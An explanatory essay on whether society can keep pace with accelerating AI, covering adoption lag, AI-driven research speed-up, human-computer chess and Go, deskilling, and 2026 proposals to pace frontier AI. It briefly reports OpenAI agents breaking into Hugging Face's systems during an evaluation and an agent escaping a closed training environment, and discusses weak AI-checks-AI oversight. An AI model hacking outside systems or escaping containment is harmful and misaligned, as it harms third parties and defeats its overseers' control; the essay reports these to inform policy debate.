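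If they are right, people and AI come close to the hopeful version of the lag model, in which AI's demands grow only as fast as people adapt. The figures from McKinsey and the Census Bureau fit this well, as do the results on METR's judgement tasks. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told *MIT Technology Review* that the models' weakness at open-ended work did not surprise him.

AI research does not depend on how quickly hospitals adopt AI. A company that makes AI can use a new model in its own research the day training ends, without a sales team, a regulator's approval or a redesigned factory. Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, while adoption among American businesses rose only gradually.

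In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, estimates that people inside Anthropic must be working about ten times as fast if the overall pace of progress has doubled. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. If only software progress has sped up, it must be going somewhat more than twice as fast, and Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Software progress depends on both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, its speed rises only with the square root of the amount of research work, so that work must have increased by a factor of four to nine. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because the easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster.

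Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and it comes from a very simple model. If experiments matter more than researchers' work, the factor would have to be even higher. Staff at Anthropic informally estimate that they are sped up by a factor of about 12, though people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them. Cotra compares Anthropic's researchers to people in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside.

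Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all of this and still be right about most of the economy. A hospital that needs three years to approve a diagnostic system will still need about three years if developers build the system faster. But this shows only that society sets the pace at which hospitals adopt AI, not that it sets the pace at which AI improves. As AI improves faster, the system the hospital eventually approves will be further behind the best ones.

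AI can harm people and organizations that haven't adopted it. During an evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which had not adopted them. Slow adoption therefore can't protect people from a capable AI hacker the way it protects them from bad medical software.

Money links the two speeds more strongly, because research is expensive and customers eventually have to pay for it. If businesses keep seeing little effect on their profits, they may not pay enough for laboratories to maintain their present pace. For now investors can pay in advance, as they did in Anthropic's recent stock market listing, so AI companies can move well ahead of their customers for some years before limited revenue slows them down.

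### Why there is no single speed ratio

Dividing the speed of AI by the speed of society doesn't measure how far people are falling behind, and the main figures show why.

| What the figure counts | Earlier | Latest | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of task AI finishes half the time | | About a working week | Tenfold a year |
| Score on ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Under 1% (March 2026) | 70.3% (November 2026) | Over 70-fold in 8 months |
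| Share of Anthropic's research led by Claude | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) | Over 26-fold in 6 months |
| OpenAI agents' success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) | Twofold in 7 months |
| Weekly users of OpenAI's products | About 800 million (October 2025) | 1.2 billion (September 2026) | 1.5-fold in a year |
| Companies reporting an effect on profit | 37% | 37% (2026) | None |

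If OpenAI's users keep increasing by half each year, their number doubles about every 20 months. The length of tasks doubles every 3.6 months, so by these measures AI is changing nearly six times as fast as society. If we measure AI by the success rate of OpenAI's agents instead of task length, it is changing only about three times as fast. If we measure society by McKinsey's figure instead of the number of users, the ratio is infinite, because a share that stays at 37% never doubles.

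Some of the figures in the table are shares, which can't grow past 100%. One that has doubled from 23% to 46% can double only once more, and Claude's share of the research can't grow even fourfold from its current level. Task length has no such limit. Shares that start near zero can also multiply many times over, which is why the second and third rows look the most dramatic. Most of the AI figures also cover less than a year, and Perreault found that change looks faster over shorter intervals.

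A single speed-up can yield different numbers, depending on what is measured. At Anthropic, the pace of AI progress has roughly doubled, while researchers may be working ten times as fast as before. Neither figure is wrong, but a ratio based on one would be five times as large as a ratio based on the other.

The most serious problem, which also affected the lag model, is that none of the AI figures measures how much people have to change because of AI. Cheap software that imitates a person's voice may barely affect scores on a reasoning benchmark, yet banks and families would have to change how they check who is calling.

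Measuring how long people and institutions take to respond to AI avoids this problem. The European Commission could first fine the makers of general-purpose models three years and eight months after ChatGPT's release, or roughly four to 15 AI generations later. The podcasters who started saying "delve" took perhaps two to eight generations to do so.

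## Can people keep up by learning from AI?

The podcasters who picked up "delve" from AI learned nothing that would help them keep up with it, but chess and Go players have had more to learn. Computers overtook the best chess players in 1997 and the best Go players in 2016, and players have since teamed up with the machines, studied them and copied them. Both games have clear winners and complete records of the moves, so researchers can measure how much this has helped them.

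### When a person and a computer could beat a computer

After IBM's Deep Blue beat him in 1997, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov suggested that people and computers should play as partners. He tried it a year later in León, Spain, where he and Veselin Topalov drew a match 3–3, each consulting a computer. From 2005 to 2008, a series of online "freestyle" tournaments allowed any combination of people and computers, including the human-computer teams that players call centaurs.

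Two amateurs won the first of these tournaments. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398, around the level of ordinary club players. Using three computers and four chess programs, or "engines", they finished ahead of Hydra, a purpose-built chess machine, and in the final beat a grandmaster who had computers and a strong human partner. They can't have won by understanding chess better. The human partner's usual job was to decide which engine to trust when the engines disagreed, according to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024).

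The machines soon needed less of this help. A team driven by Hydra won the second tournament, according to ChessBase's *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament* (2006). An engine playing alone on 32 processors came first in the qualifying round of the sixth tournament, in 2007. Only a few experienced human players qualified, as the correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel reported in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*.

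The computer scientist Kenneth Regan later used a newer engine, Stockfish 4, to compare the freestyle games with games between computers from the same years. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* reports that human-computer teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choices. But the teams' average error was slightly larger than the engines'.

By 2014 teams of humans and engines, called centaurs, had only a small advantage over engines playing alone. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports that centaurs led 53.5 to 42.5 after 18 of 29 rounds, with 59 games drawn. The centaurs had the white pieces, and so the first move, in 54 of the 96 games. Adjusting for this lowers their share of the points from about 56% to 54%, a lead that could well be luck. Most of their advantage came from preparing openings, but choosing between engines still mattered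 too. One player missed a win because several engines rated the position a draw, while his opponent had seen a different engine find the winning move.

In a larger tournament in 2017, centaurs no longer led the engines. In *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, a participant who posts as Ozymandias listed the scores after 20 games, correcting some results that had been decided by accidents such as mouse slips. Two engines had 11.5 points and the best centaurs had 11. An engine later won the tournament. In a later discussion, *$20,000 ICUC*, Ozymandias still thought that centaurs played better, but by so little that choosing between a centaur and an engine was more about style than strength. Another participant warned that because engines now drew so many games, human accidents would dominate the results.

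Correspondence chess gives people the best chance to contribute, because they have days to think about each move and may use engines. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Jon Edwards describes beating the Russian champion in a 2017 tournament with a move he had prepared in advance. Engines had overlooked it because at first it seemed to lose a piece. Edwards then became world champion in the 2020–2022 final, but with only two wins, one of them due to a clerical error. According to the forum post *32nd iccf wc statistics*, 119 of that final's 136 games were draws, and one player lost 13 of the other 17.

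The next final ended in August 2025 with 126 draws and ten wins. All ten wins were awarded because one player died suddenly, so the ten opponents who received them shared the title (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). In the final after that, every game finished by August 2026 was a draw (Tani, 2026).

So in chess, human partners could add something for perhaps 20 years after Deep Blue. Licklider had expected a "fairly long interim" before machines could do without people, and in chess it lasted about that long. Marginal Revolution notes that a program now even chooses between engines.

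If both sides play almost perfectly, though, chess probably ends in a draw, and then no partner, human or otherwise, can improve the result. The draws show that people have stopped affecting who wins at chess, but not that they would be useless in an activity with more room for improvement.

### What Go professionals learned

Go professionals compete without computers, so AI can help them only by changing how they play. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measured how much professionals' moves improved after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and tested whether players had simply memorised the machines' moves.

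The study used more than 5.8 million moves from professional Go games played between 1950 and 2021, with only the first 60 moves of each game included. For every move, KataGo, a superhuman Go program, estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move KataGo would have made. If the human move left a 47% chance and KataGo's would have left 50%, the human move scored 97 out of 100.

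After superhuman AI arrived, the score of a typical move rose by about 0.6 points. A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so against an opponent who hadn't improved, gains of that size on each move would raise the player's chance of winning by very roughly 18 percentage points.

Players also became more original. For each game, Shin and colleagues found the first move that produced a sequence never seen in any earlier game. After 2016, players made these new moves sooner, and the gap between their scores and those of other moves shrank from about 0.6 points lower to about 0.1.

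Memorisation can't explain all of this. The scores also rose for the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and for moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99% of games no longer follow a known sequence, so players have no memorised moves to repeat. Adding 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the historical record hardly changed the rise in originality, so most of the new human moves weren't copied from AI.

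The study has no comparison group, because all professionals got access to the new programs at about the same time. It also uses one AI to judge people who had been studying similar AIs, so it may overrate those who picked up the AIs' style. Still, it's hard to think of another cause for such a sudden change at that moment, after 66 nearly flat years.

### Teaching grandmasters new ideas

The Go players worked out for themselves what to learn. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract ideas from DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero and teach them to people directly. AlphaZero had learned by playing against itself, without any human games.

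AlphaZero represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers searched those numbers for patterns that went with particular plans. They kept a pattern only if it contained something absent from human games and another AI could learn it from examples. They then made puzzles from positions that illustrated each pattern they had kept.

Four grandmasters took part, three of whom were rated between 2700 and 2800, close to the top of world chess. Each first tried a set of puzzles unaided, then saw AlphaZero's answers and calculations for them, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

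All four did better the second time, and their combined score rose from 25% to 46%. One went from zero to five out of 12, another from four to seven out of 12, the third from three to five out of 12, and the fourth from six to seven out of 16.

Some of the ideas broke rules that strong players learn early. In one puzzle, AlphaZero's plan was to push a pawn near its own king to open lines for its rooks, though this normally exposes the king to attack. The grandmaster who missed this plan called it "not natural", but later found AlphaZero's move in two of four new puzzles on the same theme. Some grandmasters still followed old habits, mentioning AlphaZero's move in their comments but then playing something else.

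The gains are encouraging, but the experiment had only four players and no comparison group, so easier puzzles in the second set might explain part of them. One player improved by only one puzzle. The experiment also doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers had already discarded the ideas that looked hard to teach. The grandmasters were learning from a program that DeepMind first announced in 2017, six years before the study came out.

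### Better players and a wider gap

People can get better because of AI and still fall further behind it. In October 2017, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which had won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that defeated Lee Sedol. At the time, professional Go players' moves were improving by a fraction of a point.

AlphaGo Zero also learned entirely from games against itself. Earlier versions had started from human games, so they depended slightly on how well people played. When a professional finds a better opening now, a program that trains itself doesn't need it. The influence runs almost entirely from machine to player, as the speed argument implied it would once one side got far enough ahead.

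AI still occasionally learns from people, too. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat the Go program KataGo in 14 of 15 games by using a weakness that another AI had discovered. He slowly surrounded a group of stones while playing distracting moves elsewhere, which a decent human player would have noticed. KataGo's developers then trained it on positions of that kind. People can sometimes find or exploit a flaw in a far stronger system and so influence how it develops, although in this case they needed a machine's help to find the flaw.

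Falling behind AI has done fairly little harm to Go and chess players, because audiences still want to watch people play each other. Most workers don't have this protection. A company that needs its accounts checked has no reason to choose a human accountant over a better AI just because she has improved a lot since last year.

### When help leads to lost skill

Go players study with AI but compete alone. Many other professionals have AI beside them while they work, and this may weaken their skills.

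The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the video. In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using such a system in late 2021. When the doctors worked without the AI, the share of patients in whom they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three months before it was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after.

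If AI caused this drop, only a few months of using it cut the detection rate of doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies by about a fifth. But nobody randomly assigned the doctors to work with or without AI, the patients before and after were different people, and the centres were busier afterwards. Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, a lower rate than before it was introduced, which suggests that something besides lost skill had changed.

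Firmer evidence comes from an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school, which Hamsa Bastani and colleagues report in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). The pupils practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot that gave hints instead of answers, or only their notes and textbooks. The ordinary chatbot raised marks during practice by 48%, and the hint-giving one by 127%. All the pupils then took an exam without AI. Pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than those who had practised with only notes and textbooks, while pupils who had received hints did about as well as that group.

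So good design prevented the harm, but the pupils did 127% better during practice without any measurable learning. They had a few lessons, though, while Go professionals had years and a strong reason to study. The grandmasters also had to choose a move before they saw AlphaZero's, so they found out exactly where their thinking had gone wrong. Pupils don't get that correction if they ask for the answer first.

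### As people hand over more

The skills people need also change as they delegate more. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 218 works on how people use AI. Their paper, *Human Evolution Should be Treated as a Goal in Human-AI Co-Evolution*, describes four phases, each with a smaller human role than the last.

| Phase | What AI does | What people need |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Answers questions | Critical thinking about the answers |
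| Assistant | Drafts pieces of the work | Expertise to judge and combine the drafts |
| Executor | Carries out a whole task | The ability to monitor work they aren't doing |
| Organisation | Coordinates many other agents | The ability to set rules for a whole system in advance |

Chess teams went through a similar change. At León, grandmasters chose their own moves and used the computer to check them. Amateurs in freestyle chess mostly chose between engines, and then a program took over that choice too.

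Li and colleagues argue that developing people should be a goal in itself, not just a way to get better AI. Their list of skills looks sensible, but people have usually acquired the skills in the lower rows by doing the work in the upper ones. A programmer learns to recognise a bad design partly by having to work with one of her own. If new programmers begin by supervising agents, they'll need some other way to learn this. Research has concentrated on the earlier phases, with 128 works on the first two and 63 on the last two.

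### Why the habit of learning might disappear

People might stop learning for themselves even if they would all be better off continuing. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of culture to show how this could happen. It compares people who use AI as a complement, asking for suggestions but doing most of the work, with people who use it as a substitute, letting it produce most of the result.

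In each round of the model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person they can find. Most fall short, but results vary, and a lucky or inventive few surpass their teacher. The next round copies them, so the whole group's skill grows. The typical shortfall is α and the spread of results is β. If N people copy the same teacher, the best of them will on average beat the teacher by

β(ln N + 0.58) − α

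The average learner ends up α − 0.58β below the teacher. AI reduces α by helping the average person make fewer mistakes, but it also reduces β by making everyone's results more alike, which leaves fewer exceptional results to learn from.

In one of the comparisons that Zhong and colleagues ran, using AI as a complement cut α by 20% and β by 5%, while using it as a substitute cut both by half. To see what this does, take a group of 1,000 people with α = 5 and β = 1, values chosen only for illustration:

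| How the group uses AI | Average learner, relative to the teacher | Best learner, relative to the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | −4.4 | +2.5 |
| As a complement | −3.5 | +3.1 |
| As a substitute | −2.2 | +1.2 |

Individuals notice the results in the middle column. Whatever their neighbours do, they get better results by letting AI do the work, so others copy them and substitution spreads. But the group's rate of progress depends on the right-hand column, where substitution is the worst choice. In the simulations, groups that used AI as a substitute led at first, but groups that used it as a complement overtook them after 18 rounds.

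When everyone could copy everyone else's habits, substitution always took over. Complementary use could spread instead if people belonged to separate groups and mostly copied fellow members, because a group that kept learning then had time to pull ahead before substitution took over, and other groups began to imitate it. This is a form of group selection, in which a habit that puts individuals at a disadvantage spreads because groups that have it do better. The boundaries between groups had to be strong, though. In one set of simulations, complementary use spread reliably only when more than about 90% of copying took place within groups.

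It's hard to think of a real group so closed to outside influence. A research institute might keep its own traditions for decades, but its members read the same internet as everyone else, and chatbots will save them time too.

Zhong and colleagues' model is abstract. They acknowledge that researchers have rarely tested the older model of culture it builds on, and that AI might speed up the rounds enough to outweigh the loss of variety. The model also assumes that AI makes people's results more alike, but in Go, players became more original, at least at first.

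### How far do games carry over?

Zhong and colleagues offer one explanation. In a game, the goal is fixed, so a machine that finds better ways to reach it can show people good moves they had neglected. In open-ended work, such as art, people also have to search for new goals worth pursuing. A language model that favours what people have most often written may narrow that search.

People should stay useful for longer in open-ended work, because they help to decide what counts as success. A family planning a funeral, for example, has to decide what would have suited the person who died, and even a program with records of every funeral ever held would still need their answer. That answer changes what a good result is, whereas a human partner in freestyle chess could not change what counts as winning. METR's recent tests also suggest that AI systems are weaker at judgement than at work a computer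 can check, though that may not last.

However, people will probably find it harder to learn from AI in such work. When AlphaGo made a move that no professional would have considered, commentators at first couldn't tell whether it was a blunder, but the result of the game settled the matter within hours, and players could then safely study the move. A town that follows an AI's surprising advice to merge its two secondary schools may wait 15 years for the results, and its residents may still disagree about whether the children are better off. By then they will have received much more advice from later systems, without having learned from the first which kind of advice to trust.

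## Could the two be kept in step on purpose?

The town's residents would learn more from an AI's advice if the next system arrived later, if they could judge the results sooner, or if AI could not improve without people's help. In 2026, people in the AI industry were proposing versions of all three.

### Slowing AI down

In July 2026, employees of rival AI companies published a joint statement, Pacing the Frontier (2026), which 1,386 of them eventually signed. The signers included leading scientists at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI's capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They said the world lacks the tools to pace AI deliberately and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them, but they didn't ask for a slowdown.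 OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to agree on a pacing framework among themselves, in a letter from the New York State Assembly (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that, within nine hours on 12 September, the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed a slower pace.

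Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was one of those calling for restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers could learn a lot from them. He thinks that even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

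So far the companies have slowed by much less than that. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. It also held back some releases and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable. OpenAI says it temporarily stopped work on its strongest models in September because one of its agents had broken out of a closed training environment.

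In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models how long Anthropic's measures would delay AI development. In this model, the six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. These are medians of very wide ranges.

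Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, since six weeks may erase much of Anthropic's lead while hardly changing when the industry reaches a given capability. The mathematician Olle Häggström is much harsher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would delay reaching that level by 12 weeks.

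A waiting period is still more promising than a single delay, because it applies to every round of improvement. If a round takes six months, a 14-day wait makes it about 8% longer. If AI had cut the round to one month, the same wait would make it almost 50% longer. Amodei wants the law to set an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. With a 60-day wait, a series of models that each helped to build the next could produce at most six new models a year, however capable they became. In the mathematical models of an intelligence explosion, a minimum length for each round also prevented growth from reaching infinity by a definite date.

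The rule would still leave large gaps. A company could keep using its previous model while it waited, and each new model could be a bigger jump than the last. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are generous because they assume the rule would cover every small improvement from January 2027.

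### Who would slow down first?

Every AI company might prefer that all of them slow down, but one that slows down alone may lose customers, staff and investors to the others. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the result as a consensus that no single laboratory can act on. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, also thinks competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. The day before Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

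Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, answers that competition can also spread good practices. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies take much more interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and says it works best for whoever is in the lead. But Anthropic can stay in the lead only by building more capable models, which, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also gives its rivals a reason to go faster.

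A law could remove the dilemma within one country by binding every company at once. Companies may need the government's help even for a voluntary agreement, since some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult, according to Amodei. But nobody can pass a law that binds every country. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland answers that making superintelligent AI safe will probably take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, so the United States can't gain enough time without a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious about a deal. If the negotiations failed, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing.

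Researchers have paused their work together before. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked biologists everywhere to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, biologists complied until a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules in February 1975. But that pause lasted only seven months, and almost nobody had invested money in the technology. AI companies have promised investors rapid growth, and their rivals could gain a great deal by secretly breaking a pause.

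### Speeding people up

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested another approach in a 2017 essay, *The Merge*. He thought people and machines had already begun to merge, because phones directed what people did and social media feeds determined how they felt. He called this co-evolution. He argued that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so a successful merge is probably the best outcome. A merge might involve electrodes in the brain, or just close friendship with a chatbot. Otherwise, he wrote, people would be a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control.

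The OpenAI researcher who resigned in December 2026, vie McCoy, used the same image and now plans to work full-time on what McCoy calls Coevolution. In the posts that Huffman reproduces, McCoy suspects that AI is on course to disempower people permanently and says "voluntary slowdowns are not enough". McCoy doesn't expect extinction by default, and writes of "p(zoo)", the probability that benevolent machines will end up ruling people, instead of p(doom), the usual shorthand for the probability of catastrophe.

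McCoy argues that brain technology would let people make a better-informed decision about recursive self-improvement, and that today's AI systems could help develop it. But the plan depends on slowing AI down, because the brain technology has to arrive first. Huffman would like a device in his brain that did arithmetic, but not one connected to the internet, and he doesn't see how anyone could enforce rules to keep such a merger safe.

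Drugs are the easiest way for people to try to improve themselves, but the gains look small. In a 2017 trial, Andreas Franke and colleagues compared 39 chess players' results on the stimulants modafinil and methylphenidate with their results on a placebo. On the stimulants, the players thought longer about their moves and lost more games by running out of time. Their results improved only if the researchers left those games out or adjusted for how long the games lasted.

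Brain implants have done much more, but mainly for people who have lost an ability. Francis Willett and colleagues reported in 2023 that an implant let a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly produce 62 words a minute through a computer. That was a record at the time, though people normally speak at about 160.

Implants may not take healthy people far beyond this. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human thought and action run at about 10 bits a second. A very fast typist hits ten keys a second, but English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit of information. People who memorise packs of cards or solve Rubik's cubes blindfolded work at similar rates, so the limit is not mainly due to slow fingers. The senses take in around a billion bits a second, and the brain discards nearly all of them. Zheng and Meister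 conclude that a healthy person might as well use a telephone as a brain implant, because even with the implant they would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second.

Someone who took in 10 bits a second for 16 hours a day would absorb about 26 megabytes in a year, roughly a few phone photographs. In a reply published the same year, Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski argued that the estimate leaves out the rapid, mostly unconscious control of movement. They may be right, but such processing is little help in understanding a new AI system. A better objection is that bits don't measure importance. A head of government can approve or reject a treaty with a single bit. The rate of 10 bits a second limits how much people can read, learn and check before they decide. To raise that limit, an implant would have to change thinking itself, not just the connection.

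Genetic selection is slower still, because a selected child has to grow up. Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that choosing the embryo with the highest genetic score out of ten would raise the child's IQ by about 2.5 points on average. Better predictions could raise that figure. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2014 that choosing the best of ten might eventually add about 11 points. They also discussed repeating the selection over several generations of cells in a laboratory, which would avoid waiting for each generation to grow up. But the resulting child would still need some 20 years of growth and schooling. A child born in 2027 will turn 25 in 2052, dozens of AI generations from now.

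Uploading, or copying a person's mind into a computer, would remove the biological limits altogether. An uploaded person could in principle be copied, and could run faster on faster chips. Nobody knows how to upload a person. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram leaves out much of what a simulation would need.

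Even if enhancement worked, it might not help the people it was meant to help. In a 2015 survey of responses to the risk from advanced AI, Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy ask whether enhanced people would remain human and whether they could compete. They cite the researcher Hugo de Garis, who argued that the electronic part of a human-machine hybrid could become so powerful that the biological part would hardly matter, making the hybrid almost the same as a pure AI. They also report the inventor Ray Kurzweil's view that connecting brains to computers would let people keep pace for only a couple more decades.

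Light enhancement would keep people recognisably human but leave them far behind AI. Heavy enhancement might let them keep up by replacing most of what made them human. There could be a useful middle range, since nobody has shown that human intelligence is near its maximum. But people would have to stop enhancing themselves at the right point, and competition with other enhanced people would push them to go further.

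### Keeping people in the research

In December 2025 Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, two researchers at Meta, proposed building AI systems that are good at doing research with people, instead of systems that improve themselves. Their paper, *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, recommends that developers train and test AI on how well it helps people find problems, design experiments and interpret results, much as they now train it to write code. Each advance should then make both the AI and the human researchers better at making the next one. Licklider and Engelbart hoped for something similar in the 1960s.

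Weston and Foerster expect this to be faster as well as safer, since fully automated research may take a long time to achieve. If they are right, companies have no reason to leave people out. But they don't test the proposal in their paper, and the speed advantage lasts only as long as people add something, which in chess was about 20 years.

In its public statements, OpenAI has moved towards this position. In October 2025 it aimed to have a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, now expect AI to do a significant fraction of the company's research by that date, "in tandem with our own researchers". They say that full automation would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that people's long-term role will be to decide what is worth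 doing.

The same post still lists an automated AI researcher among OpenAI's goals. The Decoder can't tell whether the company changed its mind about what is desirable or what is achievable by 2028. If the reason was technical, people and AI might work in tandem only until the technology improves.

The main difficulty is that a rival can get ahead by removing people from the research, as the arithmetic on bottlenecks showed. A company might keep them anyway, out of caution or because their judgement is still better than the AI's. But the better the AI becomes, the more keeping them slows the company's research. Competition therefore makes it hard to keep people in the research, just as it makes it hard to slow AI down. Keeping them probably needs the same kind of agreement or law that slowing AI down would.

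The role people play in the tandem also matters. A researcher who supplies ideas keeps that role only while the ideas are good enough, whereas one whose approval the law requires keeps it as long as the law lasts, but may stop having any influence. If AI agents propose 400 experiments a day and one person has eight hours to approve them, that person has 72 seconds for each and will probably approve nearly everything. A fair test of influence is how often the person's decision changes what happens next.

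The people in the tandem are also a small and unusual group. If AI can improve only as fast as OpenAI's researchers can work with it, its pace depends on a few thousand people who already use AI agents all day, and schools and courts could still fall behind.

### Using AI to speed up institutions

Schools and courts could also change faster without any change to human brains. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. AI could do some of the slow work. For example, a ministry could use it to sort 100,000 comments on a draft rule in an afternoon, and to look for loopholes before companies' lawyers find them.

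There is some evidence that AI can help people reach agreement, which is often the slowest part. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, who discussed political questions in small groups. An AI system read each person's opinion, drafted a statement for the whole group and revised it after hearing their criticisms. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. But none of the groups had to pass a budget or live with the result, so we can infer little from the experiments about how fast a parliament could move.

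The more people use AI to supervise AI, the more they rely on the kind of system they are supposed to check. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that appeared to come from an AI. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 45%, even though they, like the others, were trained to read the scans and had them in view.

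Using one AI to check another also works less well if both tend to miss the same faults. Two independent inspectors who each miss one fault in ten will together miss only one in a hundred. But if a regulator inspects a model with a copy of that model, the copy may find almost nothing that the original missed. A regulator can reduce this risk by using a system from a different company and checking some cases by hand, though models trained on much the same text may still make the same mistakes. Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access like that of employees, would also help. Bank supervisors sometimes work this way.

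Institutions could also become faster while people lost influence over them. If an AI system drafted each new rule, predicted its effects and recommended it to a minister who always signed, society would respond to AI very quickly. But one AI system would then be responding to another, with little human involvement.

### Which speed changes, and for how long?

The lag model gives a rough way to compare these strategies. Suppose again that people close a fifth of the gap each year and that what AI requires of them doubles every six months. The share of those requirements they meet then settles at about 13%.

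| What changes | People's share | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| All AI progress stops for six weeks | Rises to 15% | Half of the gain is gone about five months after progress resumes |
| All AI progress stops for a year | Rises to 28% | Half of the gain is gone about five months after progress resumes |
| AI's demands double every year instead | 22% | As long as the limit holds |
| People adapt twice as fast | 22% | Until AI speeds up further |
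| AI's demands grow only in proportion to people's adaptation | 31% | As long as nobody can advance AI without them |

A single pause slows AI development only while it lasts, and people soon fall as far behind as before. It can still be decisive if they need the time for one particular purpose. If a safety law will take 18 months to pass and the first model it should cover is 16 months away, a two-month pause would allow the law to be in place when the model arrives.

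In the model, halving AI's speed has the same effect as doubling people's, because only the ratio matters. In practice, a few companies and governments could slow AI down within weeks if they agreed to, but no small group can make every school, court and family adapt twice as fast. An improvement on the human side would probably be harder for a rival to undo, since people don't forget what they have learned when another company releases a model. But it would not be enough if AI kept accelerating. AI progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, and another doubling across the industry would cancel out the gain in the table.

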